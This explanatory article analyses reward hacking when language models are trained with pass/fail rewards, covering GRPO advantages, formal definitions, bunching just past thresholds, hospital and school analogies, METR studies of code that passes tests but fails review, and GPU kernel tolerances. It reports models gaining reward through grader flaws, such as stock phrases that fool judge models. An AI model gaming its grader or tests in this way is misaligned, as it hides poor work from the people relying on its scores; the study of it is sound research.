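# Reward hacking at pass/fail thresholds, and how margins and combined scores reduce it

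## Rewards, proxies and pass/fail scoring

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a model's reward goes up while the quality of its work goes down. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a grader gives each of the model's outputs a number (the reward) and training shifts the model towards outputs that earned more. For language models the reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Work beyond the pass mark then earns nothing extra, and a pass by trickery earns as much as an honest one. Training can therefore produce a model that barely passes, or one that is very good at passing and at little else. The usual remedies are to raise the pass mark, use a graded score, or compute the reward from several scores.

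### How training uses a reward

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in a loop. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scored answers a little more likely and the worse-scored ones a little less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. Because nobody shows the model a correct answer, training can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally, whether that is good work or a trick.

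A widely used version of the loop is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods needed a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect on a question. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its siblings. The model writes a group of *G* answers to one question, they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage:

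$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the changes small, the method clips the effect of any single update and penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Settings vary a lot. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question and a penalty weight of 0.04, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's better-known reasoning model, used 16 answers and a weight of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

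With rewards of 0 and 1 the advantage depends on one thing, the share *p* of answers that pass. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works it out:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If 4 answers out of 16 pass, each pass gets +1.73 and each fail −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. If all pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. (The spread is then zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes dividing by the spread as a source of bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly every answer gets right or nearly every answer gets wrong. The second kind matters more for reward hacking, because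 a rare pass on a hard question gets the strongest push regardless of how the answer passed.

### True quality, score and reward

Suppose a model writes summaries. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each summary from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 70. Before training, the scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

Three quantities are in play here and it is easy to run them together. True quality is how good the summary is by the standard the designer cares about, which nobody observes directly. The score *s* is the number the grader assigns. The reward *R* is what training pays, and under a threshold reward with pass mark τ it is

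$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pass mark of 70 is two standard deviations above the average score before training. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of summaries pass. With 16 summaries per document, roughly seven groups in ten contain no pass and contribute nothing to training. When exactly one summary passes, its advantage is 3.87 whether it scored 71 or 95, and a summary that scored 69 gets the same −0.26 as one that scored 30. If the reward were the raw score instead, then in a group whose other fifteen summaries averaged 50 with a spread of 10, a 71 would earn an advantage of about 1.8, a 95 about 2.9 and a 69 about 1.7.

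Information is lost at both steps, from quality to score and from score to reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, bases a general account of reward hacking on this loss. What people want from an answer has many dimensions (truthfulness, tone, safety and so on), and every reward reduces them to one number or a few. Different behaviours can then get the same number. For example, a flawed grader can give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The survey's "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" holds that hacking follows when strong optimisation searches the resulting blind spots, and that it gets worse as the model and its grader adapt to each other.

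This description fits the summary example well, since a threshold reward discards everything about a score except which side of 70 it fell on. It needs more care as a prediction, because a coarser reward may not always be easier to hack. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many engineers reduce their scores to 0 and 1 precisely to make the grader harder to exploit. On that view, how much information a reward discards matters less than whether the part it keeps is reliable.

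### What counts as reward hacking

A proxy is a reward used in place of a goal that nobody can fully measure or write down. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars that earn reward for the mean speed of traffic. Mean speed is a sensible proxy for traffic flow at first, but it stops being one when the cars learn to block the on-ramps.

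The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy π and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if one policy can beat another on the proxy but lose to it on the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), but lower on true value. If it earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy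 still ignores the kitchen.

A pass/fail cut can be hackable in this sense even when the grader has no flaws. Suppose the score equals true quality. Policy A writes every summary at 70, while policy B writes half at 60 and half at 95. A passes every time and B half the time, so A earns more reward, but B's average quality is 77.5 against A's 70. The cut never ranks the worse of two individual summaries higher; the reversal appears only in averages over a policy's whole output. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true reward is a smooth hill and the proxy is a step that looks like a harmless simplification of it. A policy that flips a coin to choose which of two neighbouring positions to move to earns more true reward but less proxy reward than one that stays put.

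Most people would call A's behaviour unambitious rather than "hacking". Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Over the set of all policies, a proxy counts as unhackable under their definition only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all alike. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to ordinary usage. It starts from a base policy, such as the untrained model, and counts a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy does. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

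By that test, a summariser that climbs from an average of 50 to a steady 70 has only stopped improving early, which is not a hack. A summariser has hacked the reward if it finds a phrase the grader overrates and its scores rise past 70 while its true quality falls to 40. The two failures have different causes and remedies, so the word "hack" is best reserved for an output that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring.

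Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that keeping the trained policy close enough to the base policy guarantees an improvement in true reward, and that the policy must stay closer when the correlation between proxy and true reward is weaker. In the summary example, again with a perfect grader and bell-shaped scores, the correlation between passing and true quality is about 0.36 at a pass mark of 70 and would be about 0.80 at a pass mark of 50. A pass mark far out in the tail is thus a rather poor proxy at the start of training, because the 98% of summaries that fail all get the same score, whatever their quality.

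### Facts and cuts

Pass/fail rewards became popular through what *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. Mroueh lists the main types as matching a known answer, running code against tests, and checking constraints such as format. Part of their appeal is resistance to hacking. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1's reasoning training because it had seen models exploit them at scale, and when it did add preference-based rewards, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. But Mroueh cites a finding from the Tulu 3 work that checkable constraints also led to reward hacking when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak.

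"Verifiable" also covers two kinds of reward. Some rewards depend on a fact that is either true or false. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't, and no answer can be more than correct. Other rewards apply a threshold to a continuous score, such as a judge's 70 out of 100, a numerical answer within 1% of the measured value, or a summary under 200 words. In these cases the score can vary on both sides of the threshold, and someone chose where to set it. The label "verifiable" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses "rule-based" and "verifiable" as names for the same rewards, and includes among them the overlap between a predicted and a true image region, which is a continuous measure.

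For a fact, what can go wrong is the checker. Cai and colleagues model this with a hidden true reward $R^*$ of 0 or 1 and two error rates: $\rho_0$, the chance that a wrong answer passes (a false pass), and $\rho_1$, the chance that a right answer fails (a false fail). The average observed reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the average reward rises with $R^*$, so a policy that is right more often still earns more on average, though random error makes the difference smaller. The pair is therefore unhackable in Skalse's sense, however noisy the checker is within that limit.

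This assumes that the error rates are the same for every answer, which Cai and colleagues say is not true of real checkers. They cite earlier work in which language-model judges passed between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A policy can learn to write that phrase. They also cite an analysis of a rule-based checker in which more than 38% of the answers marked wrong were right, typically because of notation or formatting. Errors like these mostly mean that correct answers go unrewarded, but they can also teach a model to write in whatever notation the checker accepts.

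A pass/fail score that records a fact, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe to optimise if the checker's errors are random, but a score that cuts a continuous quantity at a threshold is hackable in the formal sense even if the grader makes no errors. Crowding just past the mark is a problem only with cuts, because an answer to 7 × 8 is either right or wrong. Setting the mark higher than needed and rewarding a graded score also apply only to cuts, since both require a quantity that varies by degree. Rewarding lucky guesses is mainly a problem with facts, and the usual remedy is to score the model's stated confidence as well. Both kinds of score need a grader, so both are vulnerable to hacks that the grader cannot distinguish from honest work. Combined rewards usually mix the two, with correctness as the fact and length or style as the continuous part.

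Some rewards combine a fact with a cutoff. A program either does its job or doesn't, but the tests that stand in for this yield a count, and "all tests pass" is a cutoff at the top of that count. Similarly, an answer may be correct or incorrect, but a judge model might report 80% confidence that it is correct, and the system might reward anything above 75%. Raising that cutoff can't make the answer more correct, though it may reduce false passes while increasing false fails. Some cutoffs are themselves facts, given what the designer wants. If a message must fit into 160 characters, then 159 is as good as 90, and nothing is lost if every message is 159 characters long. The summaries are different, because a reader would be better off with a 90 than with a 70, but both get the same reward.

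## Why an optimiser stops just past the pass mark

Giving a 70 and a 90 the same reward of 1 does not explain why training would produce 70s rather than 90s. Scores gather just past the pass mark only if better work takes more effort, was rare before training began, or does not appear before the training signal runs out. These explanations rest on different assumptions and imply different final scores.

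### When better work costs more

Take the summariser again, with an average score of 50 before training and a pass mark of 70. Suppose it could settle on any score *s*, and that reaching *s* costs

$$c(s) = \frac{(s-50)^2}{1600}$$

in units where a pass is worth 1. A score of 50 then costs nothing, 70 costs 0.25, 80 costs 0.56 and 90 costs 1. Below the mark the net payoff is just minus the cost. From the mark upwards it is 1 minus the cost, and each further point adds cost but no reward. The best choice is exactly 70, with a net payoff of 0.75.

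The particular formula hardly matters. Any cost that keeps rising with the score gives the same answer, provided a score at the mark costs less than a pass is worth. If the mark were above 90, the best choice would fall all the way back to 50, because passing would no longer pay. (An optimiser doesn't weigh any of this up, of course. Training pushes towards policies with a higher average of reward minus cost, and the calculation finds where that push ends.)

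Now let the grader make random errors, so that a summary of true quality *s* gets *s* plus some noise. At exactly 70 it passes only half the time. One more point of quality raises the chance of passing by *f*(τ − *s*), where *f* is the probability density of the noise and τ is the pass mark. The best score is the one at which that gain equals the extra cost:

$$f(\tau - s) = c'(s)$$

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. At a quality of 70, one more point adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of passing and only 0.025 to the cost, so it pays to go higher. The two sides meet at about 76, where a further point adds 0.032 to each. With a standard deviation of 1 they meet at about 72.3. (When the noise is small the equation has another solution below the mark, but that one is a minimum.)

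| Standard deviation of grader noise | Best score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 72.3 | 99% |
| 4 | 76.0 | 93% |
| 7 | 77.1 | 85% |
| 10 | 76.2 | 73% |
| 20 | 65.6 | 41% |

When grading is noisy, an optimiser aims above the pass mark to leave a buffer, and precise grading removes that buffer. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 4 to 1 makes passes more frequent but the summaries nearly four points worse. As the noise increases, the buffer grows to a peak of about seven points and then shrinks. Once the standard deviation exceeds 16, the optimiser does best by aiming below the mark, because the grade is so erratic that an extra point of quality raises the chance of passing too little to be worthwhile.

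People who face a threshold have the same incentives. Research on strategic classification examines how applicants respond to automated decisions, such as loan approvals. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can do nothing, improve, or manipulate the score without improving. Improving and manipulating each have a fixed cost and add a random number of points. An applicant takes one of these actions only if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than its cost. Applicants already past the threshold do nothing, because they have nothing to gain.

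Suppose the threshold is 70 and passing is worth 1 to an applicant. Manipulation takes effort worth 0.2 and adds 0 to 20 points, while improvement takes effort worth 0.4 and adds 10 to 30, with every amount in each range equally likely. Applicants below 48 then give up, those from 48 to 66 improve, and those from 66 to 70 manipulate. An applicant at 68 is sure to pass by improving and has a 90% chance by manipulating, but the effort saved by manipulating outweighs the 10% risk of failing. When reaching a threshold takes effort, it can therefore lead some applicants to manipulate and others to improve, depending on how far below it they start.

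In training, the "cost" could represent distance from the reference model, which GRPO penalises by β times the KL divergence. If training could only shift the summariser's whole bell curve upwards, from an average of 50 to an average of *m*, the divergence would be (*m* − 50)²/200. With β = 0.125, the penalty would be (*m* − 50)²/1600, which is the cost formula above. The summaries' scores would still have a standard deviation of 10 points. This variation would create a buffer exactly as grader noise of 10 does, so the best average would be about 76, with 73% of summaries passing.

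If higher scores take longer reasoning, a length penalty or token limit may also stop the optimiser just past the mark. Length penalties and distance penalties differ in their effect on a model that starts above the mark. Suppose the summariser already averages 80 and varies very little. A penalty on distance from the starting model leaves it there, since it incurs no penalty by staying the same. A length penalty pulls its average down towards 70, since shorter reasoning also passes.

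The third possible reason is that high-scoring summaries are hard to find. Under the original bell curve, one summary in 44 reaches 70, one in about 740 reaches 80 and one in about 32,000 reaches 90. Each sample takes computing time, which isn't subtracted from the reward but limits how many summaries the optimiser can try. With a small enough computing budget, it never finds one that reaches 90.

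### Selection without ranking

A real policy does not settle on one score. It spreads probability over a huge number of possible outputs, and training can raise or lower the probability of each. With a reward *R* and a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the objective for a single prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

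*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives

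$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula, an exponential tilt of the reference model, holds for any reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, the exponential takes only two values. Every failing output keeps its old probability times 1/*Z*, and every passing output gets its old probability times $e^{1/\beta}/Z$. For any two passing outputs *y* and *y*′, then,

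$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

Training moves probability from fails to passes but doesn't change the proportions among the passes. If scores of 71 were ten times as common as scores of 80 before training, they are still ten times as common afterwards. The ratio of tricks to honest passes also stays the same.

For the pass rate, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a closed formula. If a share *p* of the reference model's outputs pass, the best policy passes at a rate of

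$$\mu = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

In the running example *p* is about 2.3%, and a weaker penalty raises the pass rate quickly:

| Penalty weight β | Share passing | Average score of passes | Average score of all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.3% | 73.7 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 6% | 73.7 | 50.9 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 73.7 | 53.0 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 73.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.125 | 99% | 73.7 | 73.4 |

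The passes average 73.7 in every row, less than four points above the mark, because the bell curve is already low at 70 and falls quickly above it. About 73% of the passes score between 70 and 75, and only 6% score above 80. This happens even though the calculation doesn't treat better summaries as harder to write, and nothing steers the policy towards 70 itself. Passes bunch more tightly above a higher mark, averaging 5.3 points above a mark of 60 but only 2.8 above a mark of 80.

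This result depends on how scores are distributed above the pass mark. If the same 2.3% of summaries passed but their scores were spread evenly from 70 to 100, the passes would average 85 both before and after training. Selection without ranking therefore predicts crowding only where most of the reference model's passing outputs were already borderline. The cost model predicts a different pattern. With a fixed cost and a precise grader, every summary scores exactly 70, whereas selection leaves the distribution of passing scores unchanged, including the rare 85.

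The penalty keeps the mix of passes stable. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence between the reference model and the trained policy into three parts, which measure changes in the pass rate, the mix of passes and the mix of fails. A threshold reward depends only on the pass rate, so shifting the mix of passes towards 95s or 71s increases the penalty without increasing the reward. Dymetman gives the divergence for the extreme case. Producing only outputs that pass, in their old proportions, requires a divergence of −log *p*, which is about 3.8 for a mark of 70. Producing only summaries that score above 80 would require 6.6 for the same reward.

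The split also explains why the result holds when the algorithm changes. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that GRPO's penalty, as implemented, behaves like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, so the exponential formula no longer describes where training settles. But a divergence in either direction splits into the same three kinds of term, so the mix of passes still doesn't change. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers a reward for getting at least one pass in *k* attempts and arrives at the same tilt with a different effective β. Each time DeepSeek reset R1's reference model to the current policy, the pass rate could climb further, but the reset only allowed another tilt that treated all passes alike.

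Mroueh derives the corresponding formula for GRPO, which replaces the raw reward with the standardised advantage. The exponent again takes one value for passes and another for fails, and the gap between them is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where *p* is now the current pass rate. This gap is never less than 2, so GRPO tilts towards passes at least twice as strongly as a raw reward would at the same β. Mroueh also proves that the pass rate is higher than the reference model's wherever the process settles, and calls this success amplification.

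Real training runs can stop far short of the optimum. Mroueh trained a small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with β = 0.1. For questions the model sometimes solved before training, the formula gives an eventual pass rate close to 100%. After one pass through the training questions, the average success rate on the test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate on questions the model had never solved barely moved, as the theory predicts. The experiment supports the claim about the pass rate, at least in direction, but it could not test the claim about the mix because answers were scored only as correct or incorrect.

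### When the signal runs out

The tilt formula describes where training ends up. The individual training steps also favour stopping near the mark, for a separate reason that applies even without a cost or a penalty.

All passing responses in a group get the same advantage, so no update favours a 95 over a 71. The same holds for qualities other than a score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one indicator for a correct final answer and another for logically sound reasoning, but only the first enters the reward. Correct answers in a group therefore get the same advantage whether or not their reasoning is sound.

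Groups in which every output passes give no gradient, and they become common as the pass rate rises. With 16 outputs per prompt, they almost never occur at a pass rate of 50%, but they make up 19% of groups at 90% and 85% at 99%. Late in training, the model therefore learns mainly what to avoid, from the failures in the mixed groups that remain. When 15 of 16 outputs pass, each pass gets +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87.

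Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that several popular algorithms do gradient ascent on an increasing function of the pass probability *p* and differ only in which function. The function is *p* itself for REINFORCE, the basic method; close to log *p* for a method that samples answers and imitates the correct ones; and $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO with large groups and no smoothing constant. In a toy policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of passing, GRPO's function has a slope of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half the outputs pass, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. None of these functions depends on how far an output scores above the pass mark.

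Practitioners run into this loss of signal often enough that Verma (2026) devotes two chapters to it, under the name "advantage collapse", in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed training runs. The signal also collapses when nothing passes, and for a run whose reward is stuck at zero, the book's troubleshooting chart lists the variance within groups among the first things to check.

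The signal runs out only when the pass rate is high, so scores need not stop just past the mark. Without the penalty, the summariser that can only slide its bell curve still fails half the time when its average reaches 70, and the signal is then at its strongest. Its average has to reach 90 before 98% of its summaries pass. If training also narrowed the spread from 10 points to 2, an average of 74 would give the same pass rate. Loss of signal therefore leaves the model's worst summaries near the mark, and its typical summary ends up there only if the model has become very consistent.

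Scores on a prompt can change even when that prompt produces no gradient. Updates on harder prompts change the same parameters, which can move the scores on easy prompts up or down, though neither change is rewarded. Having no gradient once every response passes also has some benefit, because it stops training from pushing further on a flawed score.

### With nothing to hold the score down

If these premises are removed together, better summaries are no harder to produce, there is no reference penalty, the grader is exact and samples are unlimited. Davis and Recht show that in this case, for any of their increasing functions, a policy is optimal if all its probability lies on passing outputs. Summarisers that always score 70, always score 95 or alternate between the two are all optimal. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over this set. The claim that an optimiser lands just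 past the mark is therefore not true in general. It requires at least one of the premises removed here, or a starting point from which borderline passes are the nearest ones.

The conclusion reverses if we put the grader's noise back but raising quality still has no downside. Each extra point of quality then slightly raises the chance of passing, so the optimiser always gains by aiming higher, without limit. Threshold rewards therefore don't cause crowding near the mark on their own.

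When the objective is flat above the pass mark, where the model ends up in practice depends largely on where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training on a pass/fail reward with no explicit penalty converges to the fully passing policy closest to the initial model in KL divergence. The proof treats each training step as sampling from the current policy, keeping the passes and fitting the next policy to them, which scales the probability of every pass by the same factor. If the policy is flexible enough, the closest passing policy keeps the passes in their original proportions. The summariser's average is then 73.7 again, because training favours passing policies close to the initial model even without a penalty in the objective.

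Their experiments broadly agree with this. In one, a small network was given a handwritten digit and counted as correct if it named any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were perfect. Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy while staying closer to the original network than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels did, and the network forgot less of what it had learned before. Reinforcement learning did not find quite the closest solution, though. When the researchers computed the nearest perfect policy directly and trained a network to imitate it, that network forgot even less.

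If scores crowd just above the pass mark because of a hidden penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the crowding should depend on starting below the mark. A summariser that starts with an average of 80 and the same spread of 10 already passes the mark of 70 in 84% of cases. The closest policy that always passes averages about 83, and nothing pulls it back towards 70.

Other work casts doubt on whether real updates preserve the mix. Suppose a policy is a table with one adjustable number per output, and the probabilities come from exponentiating these numbers and scaling the results to add up to 1. Gradient ascent on the pass probability *p* changes the number for a passing output *y* in proportion to π(*y*)(1 − *p*). If one passing output is twice as likely as another, its number rises twice as much, so its lead widens. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran GRPO on a toy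 policy of this kind with three correct outputs. The ratio between the dominant correct output and the rarer ones grew throughout training, until nearly all the probability lay on the output that was initially most likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising average reward itself, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

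Dymetman traces a similar collapse to policies that cannot represent the ideal mix, which is all passes in their old proportions. In his example, there are 27 possible three-symbol sequences, and the nine whose first and last symbols match count as passes. The policy picks the third symbol without access to the first, so it cannot spread its probability over all nine and still pass every time. With a penalty weight β of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β = 0.01, it put 99.6% on just one of them. Weakening the penalty moved the policy further from the ideal mix, when it should have moved it closer.

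These are toy settings, and none of them involves a score above the mark. Applied to the summariser, they suggest that training might end with a few repeated summaries, which would have survived because they were common at the start, regardless of their quality. If a summary's chance of surviving matched its original frequency, a survivor would be as likely to score below 72.8 as above it, and would have a 6% chance of scoring above 80.

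## Evidence of crowding at thresholds in institutions and in trained models

Economists have directly measured crowding at the thresholds set by tax brackets, school standards and hospital targets, all of which give people a reason to end up just on the favorable side. The evidence on language models is less direct. Several studies have found work that passes an automatic check and is otherwise poor, but few compare a model before and after training.

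### How a bunching study works

Economists call crowding at a threshold "bunching". *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the method, distinguishes kinks from notches. At a kink, the slope of a person's options changes, as with a higher tax rate on each pound above a certain income. At a notch, the level jumps, as when someone loses a whole benefit by earning one more pound. A pass/fail reward is a notch because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark.

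To measure bunching, researchers have to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold, because they can't observe it. They usually sort people into narrow bins, fit a smooth curve to the counts in the bins away from the threshold, and extend the curve through the bins near it. The bunching is the number of people in excess of what the curve predicts. Suppose the curve predicts that 1,000 patients would leave an emergency department between 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours after arrival, but 3,000 do, an excess of 2,000. If a four-hour target only hurried along patients who would have stayed slightly longer, the bins just after four hours should together hold about 2,000 fewer patients than the curve predicts.

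The method assumes that the counts would be smooth without the threshold and that the threshold affects only people near it. The second assumption would fail for the summariser, because training moves most of its scores from around 50 to above 70. But anyone who has kept the starting language model doesn't need the fitted curve, because they can sample from that model to see the original distribution.

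The size of the excess is also hard to interpret. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) shows that it gives no information about how strongly taxpayers respond to tax rates unless the researcher assumes limits on how taxpayers differ. A large excess at a tax threshold could mean that taxpayers respond strongly, or that many would have earned about that much anyway. The summariser's scores are ambiguous in the same way, because selection without ranking leaves them clustered just above 70 even though nothing drives them toward that score.

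### Schools and hospitals

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law, judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. Chicago's schools came under it in 2002, after a similar district reform in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that both changes raised reading and maths scores in the middle of the distribution but not among the least advantaged pupils. A 2007 version of the paper reports only mixed evidence of gains among the most advantaged pupils, and suggests that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

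These results fit the explanation based on effort. A pupil just below the standard needs the least teaching to produce an extra pass, a pupil far below it may need more teaching than a pass is worth to the school, and a pupil already above it adds nothing to the count. Teaching effort crowded around the standard, but the gains don't show that pupils stopped improving once they had passed. GRPO also concentrates on borderline cases, but it does so because the other cases give it no signal, not because they take more effort.

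England's four-hour target for emergency departments produced crowding at the four-hour mark in how long patients stayed. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients (later 95%) within four hours of arrival. A patient who left after two hours counted the same as one who left after 3 hours 59 minutes. Managers could lose their jobs over poor compliance, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from a US economics research organisation.

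Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used bunching techniques to estimate that the target reduced time in the department by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Admission stops the clock, so doctors may have admitted some of the extra patients to meet the deadline. Mortality still fell by 14%. Crowding at a threshold can therefore accompany better results if meeting the target requires something that also helps patients.

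Hospitals can also meet a target dishonestly. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, who studied a six-hour target in New Zealand, describe gaming of the English targets as well documented. Recording false departure times produces the same spike at four hours as treating patients faster, so we can't tell from the spike alone which a department did. The fall in mortality is informative because the target did not reward it.

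### Code that passes its tests

For language models, the best-known comparisons come from two studies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In both, METR examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough for a software project to merge (accept into its main codebase).

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the project's own tests on 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

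The agent could not see the automatic tests, and the reviewers confirmed that no submission contained code written to satisfy particular test cases. METR excluded a few runs in which the agent found the human solution online. The passing submissions were incomplete, though there were only four, too few for the percentages to mean much. Missing tests and untidy formatting were about as common among failing submissions, which suggests that the automatic tests didn't measure these qualities.

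The second study, METR (2026), was much larger. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from a model. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjusted merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (35 points without the adjustment), and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches.

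The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help distinguish merely adequate work from false passes. A patch that fixes the issue in a clumsy style is merely adequate, while one that fails to fix the issue or breaks other code is a false pass, though the model may not have been gaming the tests. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the test pass rate rose sharply, and so did the number of passing patches with faults in their core function. This could be because the newer model is better at gaming tests, or because it gets far enough on harder issues to produce a plausible but faulty fix.

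Both studies are weak evidence that training pushed the models to the pass mark. Code that passes the tests but fails human review shows that the tests leave things out, but not why the model left them out too. A model that had never trained on test results might document its code just as badly, and neither study compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. METR suspects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems, and notes that the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

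### Numerical tolerance in GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a short program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so two correct kernels rarely agree to the last digit. Benchmarks therefore compare each element ŷ of a kernel's output with the corresponding element *y* of a reference output, and accept it if

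$$|\hat{y} - y| \le a + r\,|y|$$

where *a* is a fixed allowance and *r* is an allowance proportional to the size of *y*. This tolerance is a pass mark on a continuous quantity, the error. Kernels also compete on speed, and less precise arithmetic is often faster, so an optimiser has a reason to use up the permitted error. That is the cost explanation again, with accuracy paid for in running time.

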